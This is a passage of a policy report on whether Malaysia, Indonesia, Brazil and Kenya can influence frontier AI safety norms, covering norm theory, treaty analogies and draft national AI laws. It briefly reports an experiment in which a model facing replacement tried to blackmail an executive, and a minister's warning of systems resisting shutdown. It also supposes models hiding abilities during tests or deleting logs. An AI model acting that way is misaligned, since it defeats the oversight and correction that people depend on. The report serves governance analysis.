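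All of these polls sampled the general public, so they don't measure how Malaysian or Kenyan specialists rate catastrophic risk. In Kenya, even public opinion is hard to interpret. A nationally representative phone survey by GeoPoll found that more than 75% of respondents wanted careful management and regulation of AI and very few wanted a ban, but only 32% of Kenyans were aware of AI. In Brazil, 92% had heard of it in a June 2026 survey for the banking federation Febraban (2026). A poll on loss of control in Kenya would therefore mostly measure reactions to the interviewer's description of it.

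## The view that they can be norm entrepreneurs

If a country's citizens worry about AI but it has no frontier developer to regulate, its government can still try to change what other states consider acceptable. People who see middle-income countries as norm entrepreneurs think this could work for frontier AI. They point to small and poor states that promoted rules on weapons they did not own. It is less clear how much those rules changed the behavior of the states that owned the weapons.

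### How a norm spreads

The best-known account of this process is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998). It treats a norm as a shared view of how a state ought to behave and divides a norm's development into three stages.

During emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a first group of states. They need a way of describing the problem that makes people care, an organisation to work from, and some governments willing to back them. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, for example, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, then helped found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for the first Geneva Convention. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that they could spare captured medical staff and still win wars.

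If enough states agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Other governments then adopt it even without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, to belong, or to be respected. Women's suffrage, for example, took more than 80 years, until 1930, to reach its first 20 states, but only 20 more years to reach the next 48. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were first, and Britain and the United States followed one or two decades later. Norm entrepreneurs need a rule clear enough for everyone to recognise a breach, and someone to publicise breaches.

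Internalisation comes last, when people follow the norm out of habit and nobody debates it. Much of this happens through professional training. For frontier AI, internalisation would mean that engineers regard releasing an untested model as malpractice.

Finnemore and Sikkink offer two rules of thumb about the tipping point. It rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and some "critical states" matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its aim without them. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. France and Britain, which both produced mines, came to support the ban between those dates. The cascade happened even though the United States refused to join. The one-third figure comes from a handful of cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a good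 theory of why norms tip when they do.

Many norms never take hold. Many of the people who ran the suffrage campaign also ran a powerful temperance campaign, which failed. Norms seem to do best when they are specific, resemble existing rules, and protect innocent people from bodily harm where the chain between cause and effect is short. A rule against losing control of an AI system does poorly on the last point because the harm has not happened.

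### What the nuclear treaties changed

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison than votes for women, because a few states have them and everyone else shares the danger. States without nuclear weapons led three treaties, with quite different results.

Mexico led the negotiations for the Treaty of Tlatelolco after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The treaty opened for signature in February 1967 and created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in a densely populated region, according to CSIS's *Latin America Has Offered a Response to Nuclear Uncertainty* (2022). Members may not make, acquire or host nuclear weapons. By 1979, the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) had all ratified a protocol in which they promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. A separate protocol bars nuclear weapons from American, British,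 French and Dutch territories in the region.

The nuclear powers therefore accepted legal limits on whom they could threaten and where they could station weapons, but not on how many they built, and the world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. Some attached declarations that preserved their freedom of action. British ships carried nuclear depth charges to the South Atlantic during the Falklands War of 1982, though Britain maintains that it did not break the treaty. The treaty may have mattered more to its own members. Brazil and Argentina, which both had sensitive nuclear programmes, brought it fully into force in 1994, although their return to civilian rule and improved relations probably did more to end their rivalry.

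Ten Southeast Asian states, including Malaysia and Indonesia, signed a similar treaty in Bangkok in 1995. Its zone includes their continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore, where the nuclear powers want their submarines to move freely. By mid-2025 none of the five nuclear powers had signed the treaty's protocol, although China had said it was willing. The treaty bars its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, which none of them was close to building, and it has placed no legal limit on the nuclear powers.

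The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was the most ambitious of the three. Brazil was among its leading sponsors, and 122 states voted to adopt it in 2017, though all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks. It entered into force in 2021. By 2025 it had more than 70 parties, including Malaysia and Indonesia, which put it past the mark of one-third of states. No nuclear-armed state had joined, and all nine were modernising their arsenals. The treaty has had a small effect on investment, as some banks and pension funds have cited it when dropping companies that make nuclear weapons.

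These results suggest that support from critical states matters more than the number of supporters. Tlatelolco won over the nuclear powers partly because it required little of them, as they had few reasons to threaten Latin America with nuclear weapons. The Bangkok treaty required more and won none of them over, and the 2017 treaty required them to give up nuclear weapons altogether. Opinions differ on the zones' current value. Participants at a workshop in Rio de Janeiro organised by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, considered them one of the few bright spots in disarmament, while The Globalist's *Latin America at the Crossroads* (2025) argues that the region has lost its lead.

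Members of nuclear-weapon-free zones agreed to keep weapons off territory that could have hosted them, and Brazil also gave up a possible bomb. Few middle-income countries could train a frontier model, so most would give up nothing by promising not to train a dangerous one, and the promise would probably impress nobody. They can, however, decide whether their own hospitals, banks and ministries use a model.

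### How far an AI norm has emerged

The best evidence that states without frontier developers are starting to agree comes from a provision-by-provision comparison of legal texts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union, Brazil and Kenya. Sixteen of them had at least some provision in three or more of four areas: assessing severe risks, testing models, banning certain capabilities or uses, and reporting serious incidents.

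Only 22% of the provisions in the sample are in binding law. Bans cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Governments have adopted a common vocabulary, which fits the emergence stage of a norm but could also be the result of copying.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm exists once those who break it feel they have to explain themselves, as the United States did when it justified keeping landmines in South Korea. The equivalent for AI would be a developer that felt obliged to tell Brazil or Indonesia why it had released a model there without outside testing.

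Schwab and colleagues think that these states cannot alone write treaties that constrain frontier developers, but could create supporting tools for such treaties, such as common definitions and reporting channels. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) suggests that technically competent states that both the United States and China trust could certify compliance and mediate, because the two countries cannot reliably check each other's AI capabilities or promises. Singapore could plausibly do this, but most middle-income countries cannot for now because they lack their own testers.

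It might be easier to start with a norm about a harm that people already recognise. Schwab and colleagues point out that whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls. A ban on releasing models that can do this would protect obvious victims, and there are few steps between cause and harm. It would also establish that developers have duties to countries where they have no office, a principle that any later rule on biological weapons or loss of control would need.

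### A study of Southeast Asia

*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) makes the fullest argument that a developing region can shape AI safety norms. Brookings and AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, released the report in August 2025. It draws on six online roundtables held between September 2024 and March 2025, with 29 invited panellists and more than 1,000 participants. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had a session, Malaysia and Thailand shared one, and the region's other six countries shared two.

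They found that every government in the region recognises that AI matters, but for different reasons. Malaysia hopes it will help the country reach high-income status, while the Philippines worries about jobs in its outsourcing industry. They also found that policymaking is pragmatic, and that governments often adapt foreign texts and prefer voluntary guidelines to binding law. The region's diversity helps because countries have complementary strengths, but it also makes agreement harder because the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) decides by consensus. Finally, they found that governments share practical problems such as poor data, weak cybersecurity, small budgets and a lack of specialists.

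Chua and colleagues rate preparation for frontier systems as urgent and important. They rate catastrophic risk, which they define by examples such as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, as important but less urgent for the region, because many countries still need basic capacity. They would assign catastrophic risk to ASEAN so that national ministries could concentrate on more immediate harms. A special taskforce would monitor advanced systems, run scenario exercises, send pooled experts to standards bodies and develop a common ASEAN position. After a review, it would close or merge into an existing working group unless members agreed to renew it. Japanese and EU funds could help pay for it.

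A shared team would reduce the load on each country's few specialists and provide the organisation that norm entrepreneurs need. But consensus gives each government a veto, so a common position might be too vague to persuade anyone. Chua and colleagues suggest letting willing members go ahead without the rest, as ASEAN sometimes does in economic matters. Two months after their report was published, ASEAN's leaders declared support for a regional safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE, which Malaysia had been promoting since before the report.

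The method has several weaknesses, some of which Chua and colleagues acknowledge. The country profiles reflect what panellists chose to raise, and the presence of officials may have steered discussion towards government policy. Panellists also reviewed the profiles of the countries they had spoken about. The roundtables did not discuss the recommendations directly, so the recommendations are the views of three authors, one of whom co-founded AI Safety Asia. In an accompanying survey, close to 70% of participants wanted governments to focus on societal risks rather than existential ones. These participants had chosen to attend AI safety events, so they may not represent the region. The two options also left little room for a disaster that kills thousands but does not threaten humanity.

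The report's evidence also supports the rule-taker view more than its conclusions suggest. Chua and colleagues describe Southeast Asia as pioneering its own approach, with open-source safety tools and language models trained on regional languages. But they also describe Thai and Vietnamese drafts that borrow from the EU, and call frontier and catastrophic risks a major blind spot across the region. The region may well be inventive in applying AI rules, but that does not show it has proposed a norm for the most capable models.

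### Plans for coalitions

In 2025 and 2026, writers proposed several ways for countries outside the United States and China to gain influence over advanced AI by acting together. Most of these plans rely mainly on rich countries.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), to which Yoshua Bengio contributed, proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models jointly. They would pool computing power, researchers and data, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Members would then have a developer of their own to regulate. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* adds that most of the world's top researchers are in countries other than the two leading AI countries. Money is a bigger obstacle, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* projects that five American companies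 will make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, which no coalition could match. It recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses of AI.

Other plans rely on bargaining. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan use America's need for allies against China to bargain with it. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that countries pool their control of scarce parts of the AI supply chain and use it to demand access to frontier models. Such plans offer little to Kenya, which makes no chips or chip-making machines.

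Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) is more relevant to poorer states. It followed Anthropic's release of Mythos to 12 partners and more than 40 other organisations, which left most governments without access. Chatham House recommends building on an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Countries in the network could warn one another of threats, send joint response teams and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. The companies have reason to negotiate because they want governments as trusting customers and want to avoid a widespread failure of computer systems. Such cooperation would mostly help countries defend themselves, and would not give them a say in what developers build.

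The most drastic plan comes from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty against building AI that far exceeds human abilities, without waiting for either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Penalties would rise in fixed steps, from sanctions to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.

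The population condition gives large middle-income countries unusual weight. The EU and India alone would just about meet both conditions. Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya together have roughly 7% of the world's people and 4% of its GDP, so they could help but not lead. Joining would also conflict with the priorities of governments that put development first, because members would have to restrict the American and Chinese AI services that their businesses increasingly depend on.

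*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would cap the scale of training and check compliance by tracking chips. This would reach the developers directly, but other states would mostly be accepting rules that the two powers had agreed on.

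Large coalitions also tend to fade. About 60 states joined the Alliance for Multilateralism, which France and Germany launched in 2019, but International Policy Digest finds little trace of it seven years later. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, prefers small groups whose members have complementary strengths. These would be easier to hold together, but they would include far fewer than a third of the world's states.

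### Whether a norm can bind a developer

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks most of this effort is misdirected. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that countries without frontier developers cannot steer development in the United States or China. If a foreign rule became burdensome, the developer would ask Washington for help, and few governments would risk retaliation. Leicht expects little from the campaign at the UN for AI "red lines" because the UN has no power over an issue when a major power objects. Regulating from abroad worked best when technology was a matter for specialists, and AI is now too prominent for that. Leicht would have these countries use their limited influence to defend against misuse and protect their economies. The examples are mostly European, but the argument applies more strongly to Kenya,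 which has a much smaller market to withhold.

One reply is that a norm can spread without the agreement of great powers. Petrova, a political scientist, studied the 1997 ban on landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, both of which the United States, Russia and China opposed. Petrova argues that such norms can spread because of great-power opposition, when campaigners and the states leading the effort push for change.

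The comparison with AI is only partly convincing. A country that gives up landmines protects its own people whether or not the United States does the same, but a dangerous model trained in California could cause harm in countries that had signed a treaty against such models. Even successful norms can weaken. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

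How much the objection matters depends on whose conduct the norm is about. Governments can adopt a norm of collecting incident reports, or of not buying a model for hospitals until someone independent has tested it, without the agreement of the United States or China. A norm about how companies train models does require their agreement because they are the critical states, and the 2017 nuclear treaty is a fair guide to what happens when such states stay out.

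A foreign norm could still reach developers through politics in their home countries. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how campaigners who hold a minority position at home use international norms to strengthen their case, and a Californian legislator could do the same with a standard that 70 countries had adopted. Leicht expects foreign support to weaken the case instead, because American opponents already attack AI safety proposals as European imports. Either could happen, depending on who is in office and whether anything has gone badly wrong, as it had before the Red Cross was founded after a battle and the Treaty of Tlatelolco was signed after a nuclear crisis. Schwab and colleagues cite separate Chatham House research concluding that meaningful global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a crisis that crosses borders, and only where institutions already exist to build on.

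## Do Malaysia and Indonesia plan for catastrophic AI risk?

Malaysia has begun to plan for catastrophic AI risk, but Indonesia has hardly started. Malaysia's digital minister has told parliament that AI systems may defy instructions and avoid shutdown, and the government is planning a safety institute and a system for reporting AI incidents. Indonesia's government has concentrated on using AI for economic growth, although its officials also worry about cyberattacks by AI. Neither country had an AI statute by early December 2026, so most of the evidence is ministers' descriptions of drafts. Much of it comes from state news agencies, which tend to report ministers' plans without questioning them.

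### From guidelines to a bill in Malaysia

Malaysia started with voluntary rules, the National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, which the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation published in September 2024. One of their seven principles combines reliability, safety and control. The guidelines may influence a cautious bank or hospital, but they cannot legally require foreign developers to share test results or local companies to report accidents.

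Malaysia's Ministry of Digital is drafting an AI Governance Bill. When the minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described it in June 2026, its main targets were deepfakes and other synthetic content, and he called it a "preventive layer" on top of existing laws, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). By late July the plans sounded broader, with the bill set to cover AI systems throughout their life cycle and the companies that develop and deploy them, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026).

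The timetable has slipped a little. In September, Gobind expected to table the bill that quarter or, at the latest, in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). By October, only the 2027 date remained. The delay could matter because parliament's term ends in December 2027, and pending bills lapse when parliament dissolves. An early election would leave even less time.

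### Whom the bill would regulate

Gobind gave a fuller account in parliament on 24 June, reported in Astro Awani's *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI* (2026). He said that AI has no legal personality, so the law has to hold the people and organisations that develop, supply, operate or use a system responsible for the harm it does. The government is considering making them accountable for every stage from development to retirement or withdrawal. A system that was safe at first can become risky when someone modifies it, connects it to other systems, or uses it in a new setting or on people its designers did not have in mind.

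The idea of a life cycle describes frontier models well. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that answers questions about visiting hours, then connects it to patient records and lets it order medicines. An American company trained the model, a local firm built the chatbot and the hospital extended it. A life-cycle rule would let a regulator question each of them about its own part.

The rule would address catastrophic risk only if the American company counts as a developer under Malaysian law. If "developer" means the local firm, the one organisation that can check the model for dangerous capabilities before release would have no duties. California's SB 53 largely avoids this ambiguity by defining frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The definition of "developer" will probably matter more for frontier risk than any other part of Malaysia's bill.

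Gobind also told parliament that the bill would leave crime, consumer protection and intellectual property to the agencies that already deal with them. He said the government does not intend to control what AI systems produce and would rather reduce risks before they cause harm. Not controlling outputs matters little for catastrophic risk, since checking a model before release does more good than policing its answers one at a time. Relying on existing agencies, however, could leave a gap. Police can investigate someone who tries to make a biological weapon, and health officials can respond to an outbreak, but neither is responsible for overseeing the AI model involved.

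### Duties for high-risk systems and children's chatbots

Malaysia's new AI bill would impose stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight on high-risk systems, according to The Star's *Gobind: High-risk AI systems to face stricter safeguards under new Bill* (2026). How much this would reduce catastrophic risk depends on whether Malaysia defines "high-risk" only by use, as the EU does, or also by a model's capabilities. Under a definition based only on use, a hospital might have to test whether a model reads X-rays correctly, but nobody would have to test it for dangerous capabilities.

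The most specific duty the ministry has announced would apply to companies that make chatbots or apps for children. They would have to design these products to be safe, reassess their risks regularly and screen out harmful material, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). This fits Schwab and colleagues' suggestion that states begin with a harm everyone recognises. It also shows that the ministry is prepared to regulate how companies design a product as well as how customers use it.

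The duty is narrow, however. A general-purpose chatbot is not aimed at children, even if millions of them use it, and the company that designs a children's app often did not train the model behind it. To make the duty a rule on frontier risk, legislators would have to extend it from apps to models and from harmful content to dangerous capabilities.

Malaysia's government is also considering a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which developers, companies and agencies could test and improve AI systems before wider use. This would mostly help local products, because a frontier developer that already serves Malaysians over the internet would have little reason to take part.

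### Incident reports and a safety institute

Plans for incident reporting have become firmer. In June, Gobind said the government was studying the idea. On 24 November, he told parliament that the bill would introduce a reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Officials would look for patterns in the reports and add or improve safeguards as new weaknesses appeared. To avoid duplication, they would use each sector's existing channels, with the health ministry covering mental health and the ministry for women, family and community development covering social protection.

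Malaysia's government is working on crisis protocols and mandatory responses for high-risk areas, which would be based on risks that officials detect by monitoring each sector. Gobind gave the example of children who become emotionally dependent on AI companions. The planning he described starts from harms to individual users rather than from large-scale emergencies such as a power grid failure.

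Using existing channels makes sense for a country with few specialists. A doctor is more likely to report a dangerous error to a familiar health authority than to a new AI office. Existing channels work less well for incidents that belong to no sector. If a developer in California discovered that its model had been hiding its abilities during tests, it would have no obvious Malaysian ministry to tell, even though Malaysian companies were using the model. The bill's value for frontier risk will therefore depend on whether developers as well as users have to report incidents, and whether they have hours or months to do it.

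The planned Malaysia AI Safety Institute could fill part of this gap. It would be part of AI Malaysia, which Gobind wants to provide expertise on how well AI works and what risks it brings. Xinhua reports that the institute would research, test and assess AI safety risks, and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for any sector that needs them. These are the usual functions of an AI safety institute, and they are more ambitious than a committee's review of ethics statements.

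The institute could begin with open-weight models, which it could run on its own computers without anyone's permission. It could usefully check whether models refuse dangerous requests in Malay as reliably as in English, which foreign testers have less reason to examine. Testing closed models properly would be harder, because the institute would need either the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access, which the bill would have to provide. The institute will also have to compete for staff with companies that pay much better. Malaysia's role in promoting the regional network ASEAN AI SAFE might help if members share testers and results.

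### What the minister said about loss of control

Closing the digital ministry's part of the 2027 budget debate on 28 October 2026, Gobind said the government was aware of the risks of autonomous AI, including systems that act against human instructions and avoid shutdown, as Anthropic had reported. The minister added that these risks called for stronger AI ethics and safety to protect national sovereignty. Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama, reported the remarks in *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*, published by Astro Awani.

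Gobind's description matches the definition of loss of control almost exactly, and goes well beyond the usual call for a human to review automated decisions. Ministers in countries without frontier developers rarely say this in parliament while drafting an AI bill.

Gobind did not name a specific Anthropic report, but the company has published several relevant experiments. In one from 2025, researchers gave its Claude model access to the email of a fictional company. The model found out that an executive planned to replace it, and often tried to blackmail the executive to prevent this. In this simulation, the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Malaysia's government learned of the danger from a company that sells the technology, and its own safety institute is supposed to reduce its dependence on such companies.

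Gobind presented the bill as a response to autonomous AI, but the details in the statement were about other issues that the bill would address, particularly impersonation and false information that is hard to detect or trace. Three technical projects would provide guidance and safety testing: an AI ethics code, a platform for AI standards and MY-AISafe. The budget also included plans for a "sovereign AI cloud" to protect strategic government information.

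Some of the announced measures could help with loss of control indirectly:

- Human oversight would help if the law required operators to keep a way of stopping a system that does not depend on the system's cooperation. An official who merely approves its decisions would not be enough.
- Testing would help if the institute or MY-AISafe examined how models behave when someone tries to shut them down.
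- Incident reports could reveal early and minor cases, such as an AI agent that deletes its own activity logs.
- Life-cycle accountability would make it clearer who has to withdraw a faulty system, and who pays afterwards.
- A sovereign cloud would let Malaysian operators cut the power to models running there, but not to copies of the same models abroad.

As Gobind has described them, none of these measures would require a developer to test for resistance to shutdown or to tell Malaysia what it found. The government may also be reluctant to impose such requirements. In the same speech, Gobind called for a "pragmatic" approach to data sovereignty that would keep Malaysia open to international trade and cooperation.

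Even a modest provision could have a large effect. Malaysia can regulate its own power companies, ports and hospitals whatever happens in California. It could require them to keep an independent off switch for any AI agent that controls important equipment, to limit what the agent can access, and to buy only from developers that share the results of their shutdown tests. The last condition would put some pressure on developers without Malaysia having to enforce its law abroad.

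### Indonesia's strategy, roadmap and regulations

Indonesia's oldest plan is the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2020–2045, which a government technology agency published in August 2020. Its five priority areas are health, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities. It was published more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, when few governments were thinking about general-purpose models. In Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026), Nezar Patria, the deputy minister for communication and digital affairs, argues that even a ten-year policy might be too slow to change.

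In August 2025 the ministry published a white paper on a national AI roadmap for public comment, along with draft ethics guidelines. The white paper's proposals are not binding. The government now wants to turn the two documents into presidential regulations, one for the roadmap and one for AI ethics.

In June 2026 the minister, Meutya Hafid, said the ministry would supply only a broad "umbrella" regulation and other parts of government would write detailed rules for their own sectors, according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). The framework would prioritize ten areas, including food security, health, education, finance, energy, transport, and politics, law and security. Meutya cited World App as an example of why Indonesia needs AI rules. The app had paid people for scans of their eyes until the government blocked it in 2025. Indonesia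 later temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok also, so it can act against a foreign service without an AI law.

Indonesia's roadmap is mainly a plan for using AI. It covers ministries and regional governments from 2026 to 2029 and aims for "economic growth through development, facilitation and use of AI" (Widianto, 2026, *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs*). One of the programmes that would use AI is President Prabowo Subianto's free-meal scheme, which costs about $15 billion. The government hopes AI will raise GDP by 12% (Perwitasari, 2026, *Pemerintah Bakal Integrasikan AI ke Program Utama, Termasuk Program MBG*). The regulations also have an economic purpose, since the ministry presents them as a way to encourage productive use of AI (Antara News, 2026, *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology*).

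Officials' accounts of the two regulations mention no rules for frontier models. Patria came closest to the subject in September, when he said nobody had expected generative AI to become so powerful or to have so many unforeseen consequences, "even for its own developers". He was explaining why the roadmap should be short, though his remark is a good argument for testing models before release.

Leaving the details to each sector has the same weakness as a law that regulates only the uses of AI. Health and finance officials can write rules for hospitals and banks, but nobody has to address a model's dangerous capabilities unless the umbrella regulation makes someone responsible for them.

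### Whether the president has signed the regulations

Reports from mid-2026 give different impressions of whether the roadmap regulation was in force. On 11 June, Meutya said the ministry was still drafting both frameworks. Less than two weeks later, Widianto wrote about what the roadmap regulation "lays out", and the present tense could suggest that it was already in force. But the government was still preparing the roadmap and the ethics rules on 17 July, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026). Two days later, as Indonesia became a founding member of WAICO, Pernando's *Indonesia Jadi Pendiri Organisasi AI Dunia, Roadmap Disiapkan* (2026) reported that the country was speeding up work on the roadmap.

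The July reports make a signature in June very unlikely, so Widianto was probably describing a draft. In September, Patria still described the ethics rules as unfinished. He described the roadmap's design as settled but did not say that Prabowo had signed it. Both regulations are therefore best treated as unsigned drafts as of September 2026. The roadmap's first year was nearly over by then, although ministries can carry out much of an AI adoption plan without waiting for a regulation.

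### Why critics want a statute

*Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future*, a September 2026 editorial in The Jakarta Post, called executive orders and decrees "fundamentally insufficient for a technology this consequential". Indonesian law partly supports this complaint. A presidential regulation ranks below a statute, and a president can replace it without a vote in parliament. It also cannot create criminal penalties, which only statutes and regional regulations may contain. A presidential regulation could set rules for how ministries buy and use AI, but it would be a weak basis for punishing a company that concealed a dangerous incident.

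The government's approach also has advantages. A regulation is quicker to issue and easier to revise than a statute, which matters when models change every few months. Sector ministries also know their own hospitals and power stations. Indonesia could combine the two approaches by putting lasting duties and penalties in a statute and technical details in regulations.

Parliament has started to move in that direction. In November 2026, Commission I of the House of Representatives, which deals with defence, foreign affairs and communications, proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme (CNN Indonesia, *Komisi I Usul RUU AI Masuk Prolegnas di DPR*, 2026). A week later, the House's legislation committee and the government agreed on a list of 62 priority bills (Al Fiqri, *Baleg DPR-Pemerintah Sepakati 62 RUU Prioritas 2027, Ini Daftarnya*, 2026). The full House then approved 64 (Faisol,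 *DPR Setuju 64 RUU Masuk Dalam Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, Siap Dibahas*, 2026). The two added bills concerned human trafficking and disability, so the AI bill, which is on the final list (Liputan6, *64 RUU Masuk Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, dari AI sampai Pemilu*, 2026), was presumably among the original 62 and had the government's agreement.

The House promises to consider the bills on the list, but it often fails to finish its priority bills within the year. Indonesia is therefore at an earlier stage than Malaysia, whose ministry has been drafting its bill for months.

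### What Indonesian leaders say about severe risks

Indonesia's leaders sometimes speak about AI in grave terms. *Presiden Prabowo Ingatkan Dampak Teknologi* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Prabowo named AI alongside nuclear technology as an advance with destructive potential. The same month, Meutya discussed a meeting with Yoshua Bengio and stressed the need for regulation to reduce AI's risks, according to CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bertemu 'Bapak AI' Dunia, Ini yang Dibahas* (2026). Neither went as far as Gobind, who described a specific way people could lose control of an AI system.

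Concern about AI seems most likely to lead to rules in cybersecurity. According to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026), the communications ministry was preparing regulation in November in response to attacks by AI agents. It was also working with the national cyber agency, BSSN, to anticipate more dangerous kinds of attack, the article reported. If the rules covered power grids and hospitals, they would address one kind of catastrophic misuse, even if officials never called it that. They would probably do more to protect Indonesian networks than to change the models that attackers use.

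### How the two countries do on the five tests

The older documents in both countries are voluntary, so they impose no duties on developers and require no incident reports. The table therefore covers the newer plans: Malaysia's bill and safety institute, and Indonesia's two draft regulations and planned cyber rules. It shows what ministers and officials had announced by late November 2026, and the final texts could differ.

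| Test | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Names loss of control | Yes, in a minister's statement; no provision announced | No |
| Names mass-casualty misuse | No | Partly, through planned rules on attacks by AI agents |
| Places duties on model developers | Partly; the bill would cover developers, but perhaps not foreign companies that train frontier models | No |
| Creates a testing body | Planned | No |
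| Requires incident reports | Planned | No |

Malaysia's plans are not yet law. If it carries them out, it will pass the tests on a testing body and incident reports, and perhaps the one on developers' duties. That would be a strong result for a country with no frontier developer. California's SB 53, by comparison, does not create a testing body. Indonesia's only partial pass is generous, because an attack by AI agents could mean anything from theft to a power grid failure.

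### Words and legal duties

Malaysia's minister named loss of control over AI as a danger at the end of a budget debate. The speech created no binding obligations and does not show that the minister has decided how to address the danger. The most specific duties announced so far are to protect children from harmful chatbots.

A law can also reduce a risk it does not mention. If Malaysian hospitals had to report every serious AI failure, they would have to report a system that ignored an order to stop, even if the drafters were thinking of wrong diagnoses. An Indonesian rule requiring power companies to defend themselves against AI agents would be useful whether an agent belonged to a criminal or had escaped its operator's control. Such rules would not cover what developers do before release, including whether they test for these dangers.

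The three views of middle-income countries each explain part of this. Indonesia's roadmap puts development first, while Malaysia has chosen to start with present harms by focusing on deepfakes and children. Malaysia relies on Anthropic for its knowledge of loss of control, which fits the rule-taker view, although it has borrowed a warning rather than a law. The safety institute is the best evidence that Malaysia could help create a norm, provided the institute publishes findings that other governments use.

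Gobind's statement may matter most when the bill reaches parliament. Members can ask which clause covers the systems the minister warned them about, and whether an operator would have to report one that resisted being shut down. Indonesian legislators will have more freedom, because they are starting later and can see how Malaysia answers these questions.

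## Do Brazil and Kenya plan for catastrophic AI risk?

Brazil has gone further than Kenya. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that would make developers of powerful general-purpose models document their tests and report serious incidents, but the bill has been stuck in the lower house since. Kenya's government has a strategy for growth through AI, and a Senate committee wants to shelve the country's first AI bill. Neither country had an AI statute by early December 2026. The text of both countries' bills is public, whereas most of the evidence for Malaysia and Indonesia was ministers' descriptions of drafts.

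### How Brazil's bill stalled

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced bill PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. A temporary committee rewrote it under Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur (the member who drafts a committee's report and revised text). The committee's first attempt to vote on that text failed. Brasil de Fato blamed lobbying by technology companies and the national industry confederation, together with resistance from right-wing parties.

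The committee received nearly 200 amendments and approved the bill after the parties struck a deal (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 without recording individual votes, and Congresso em Foco names only three senators who spoke against it. The drafters had already removed the algorithms that rank social media posts from the list of high-risk systems, a change the large platforms had wanted.

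The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's official record. More than a year later, the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still working on a report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, said in June 2026 that progress depended on first reaching an understanding with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Senate's agreement matters because, under the constitution, any changes deputies make to a Senate bill go back to the senators, who can reject them.

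In July the Chamber put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill was still under discussion on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). A new Congress takes office in February 2027. The Chamber shelves many unfinished bills at the end of a term but exempts those that came from the Senate, so this one should survive, though the new deputies could rewrite it.

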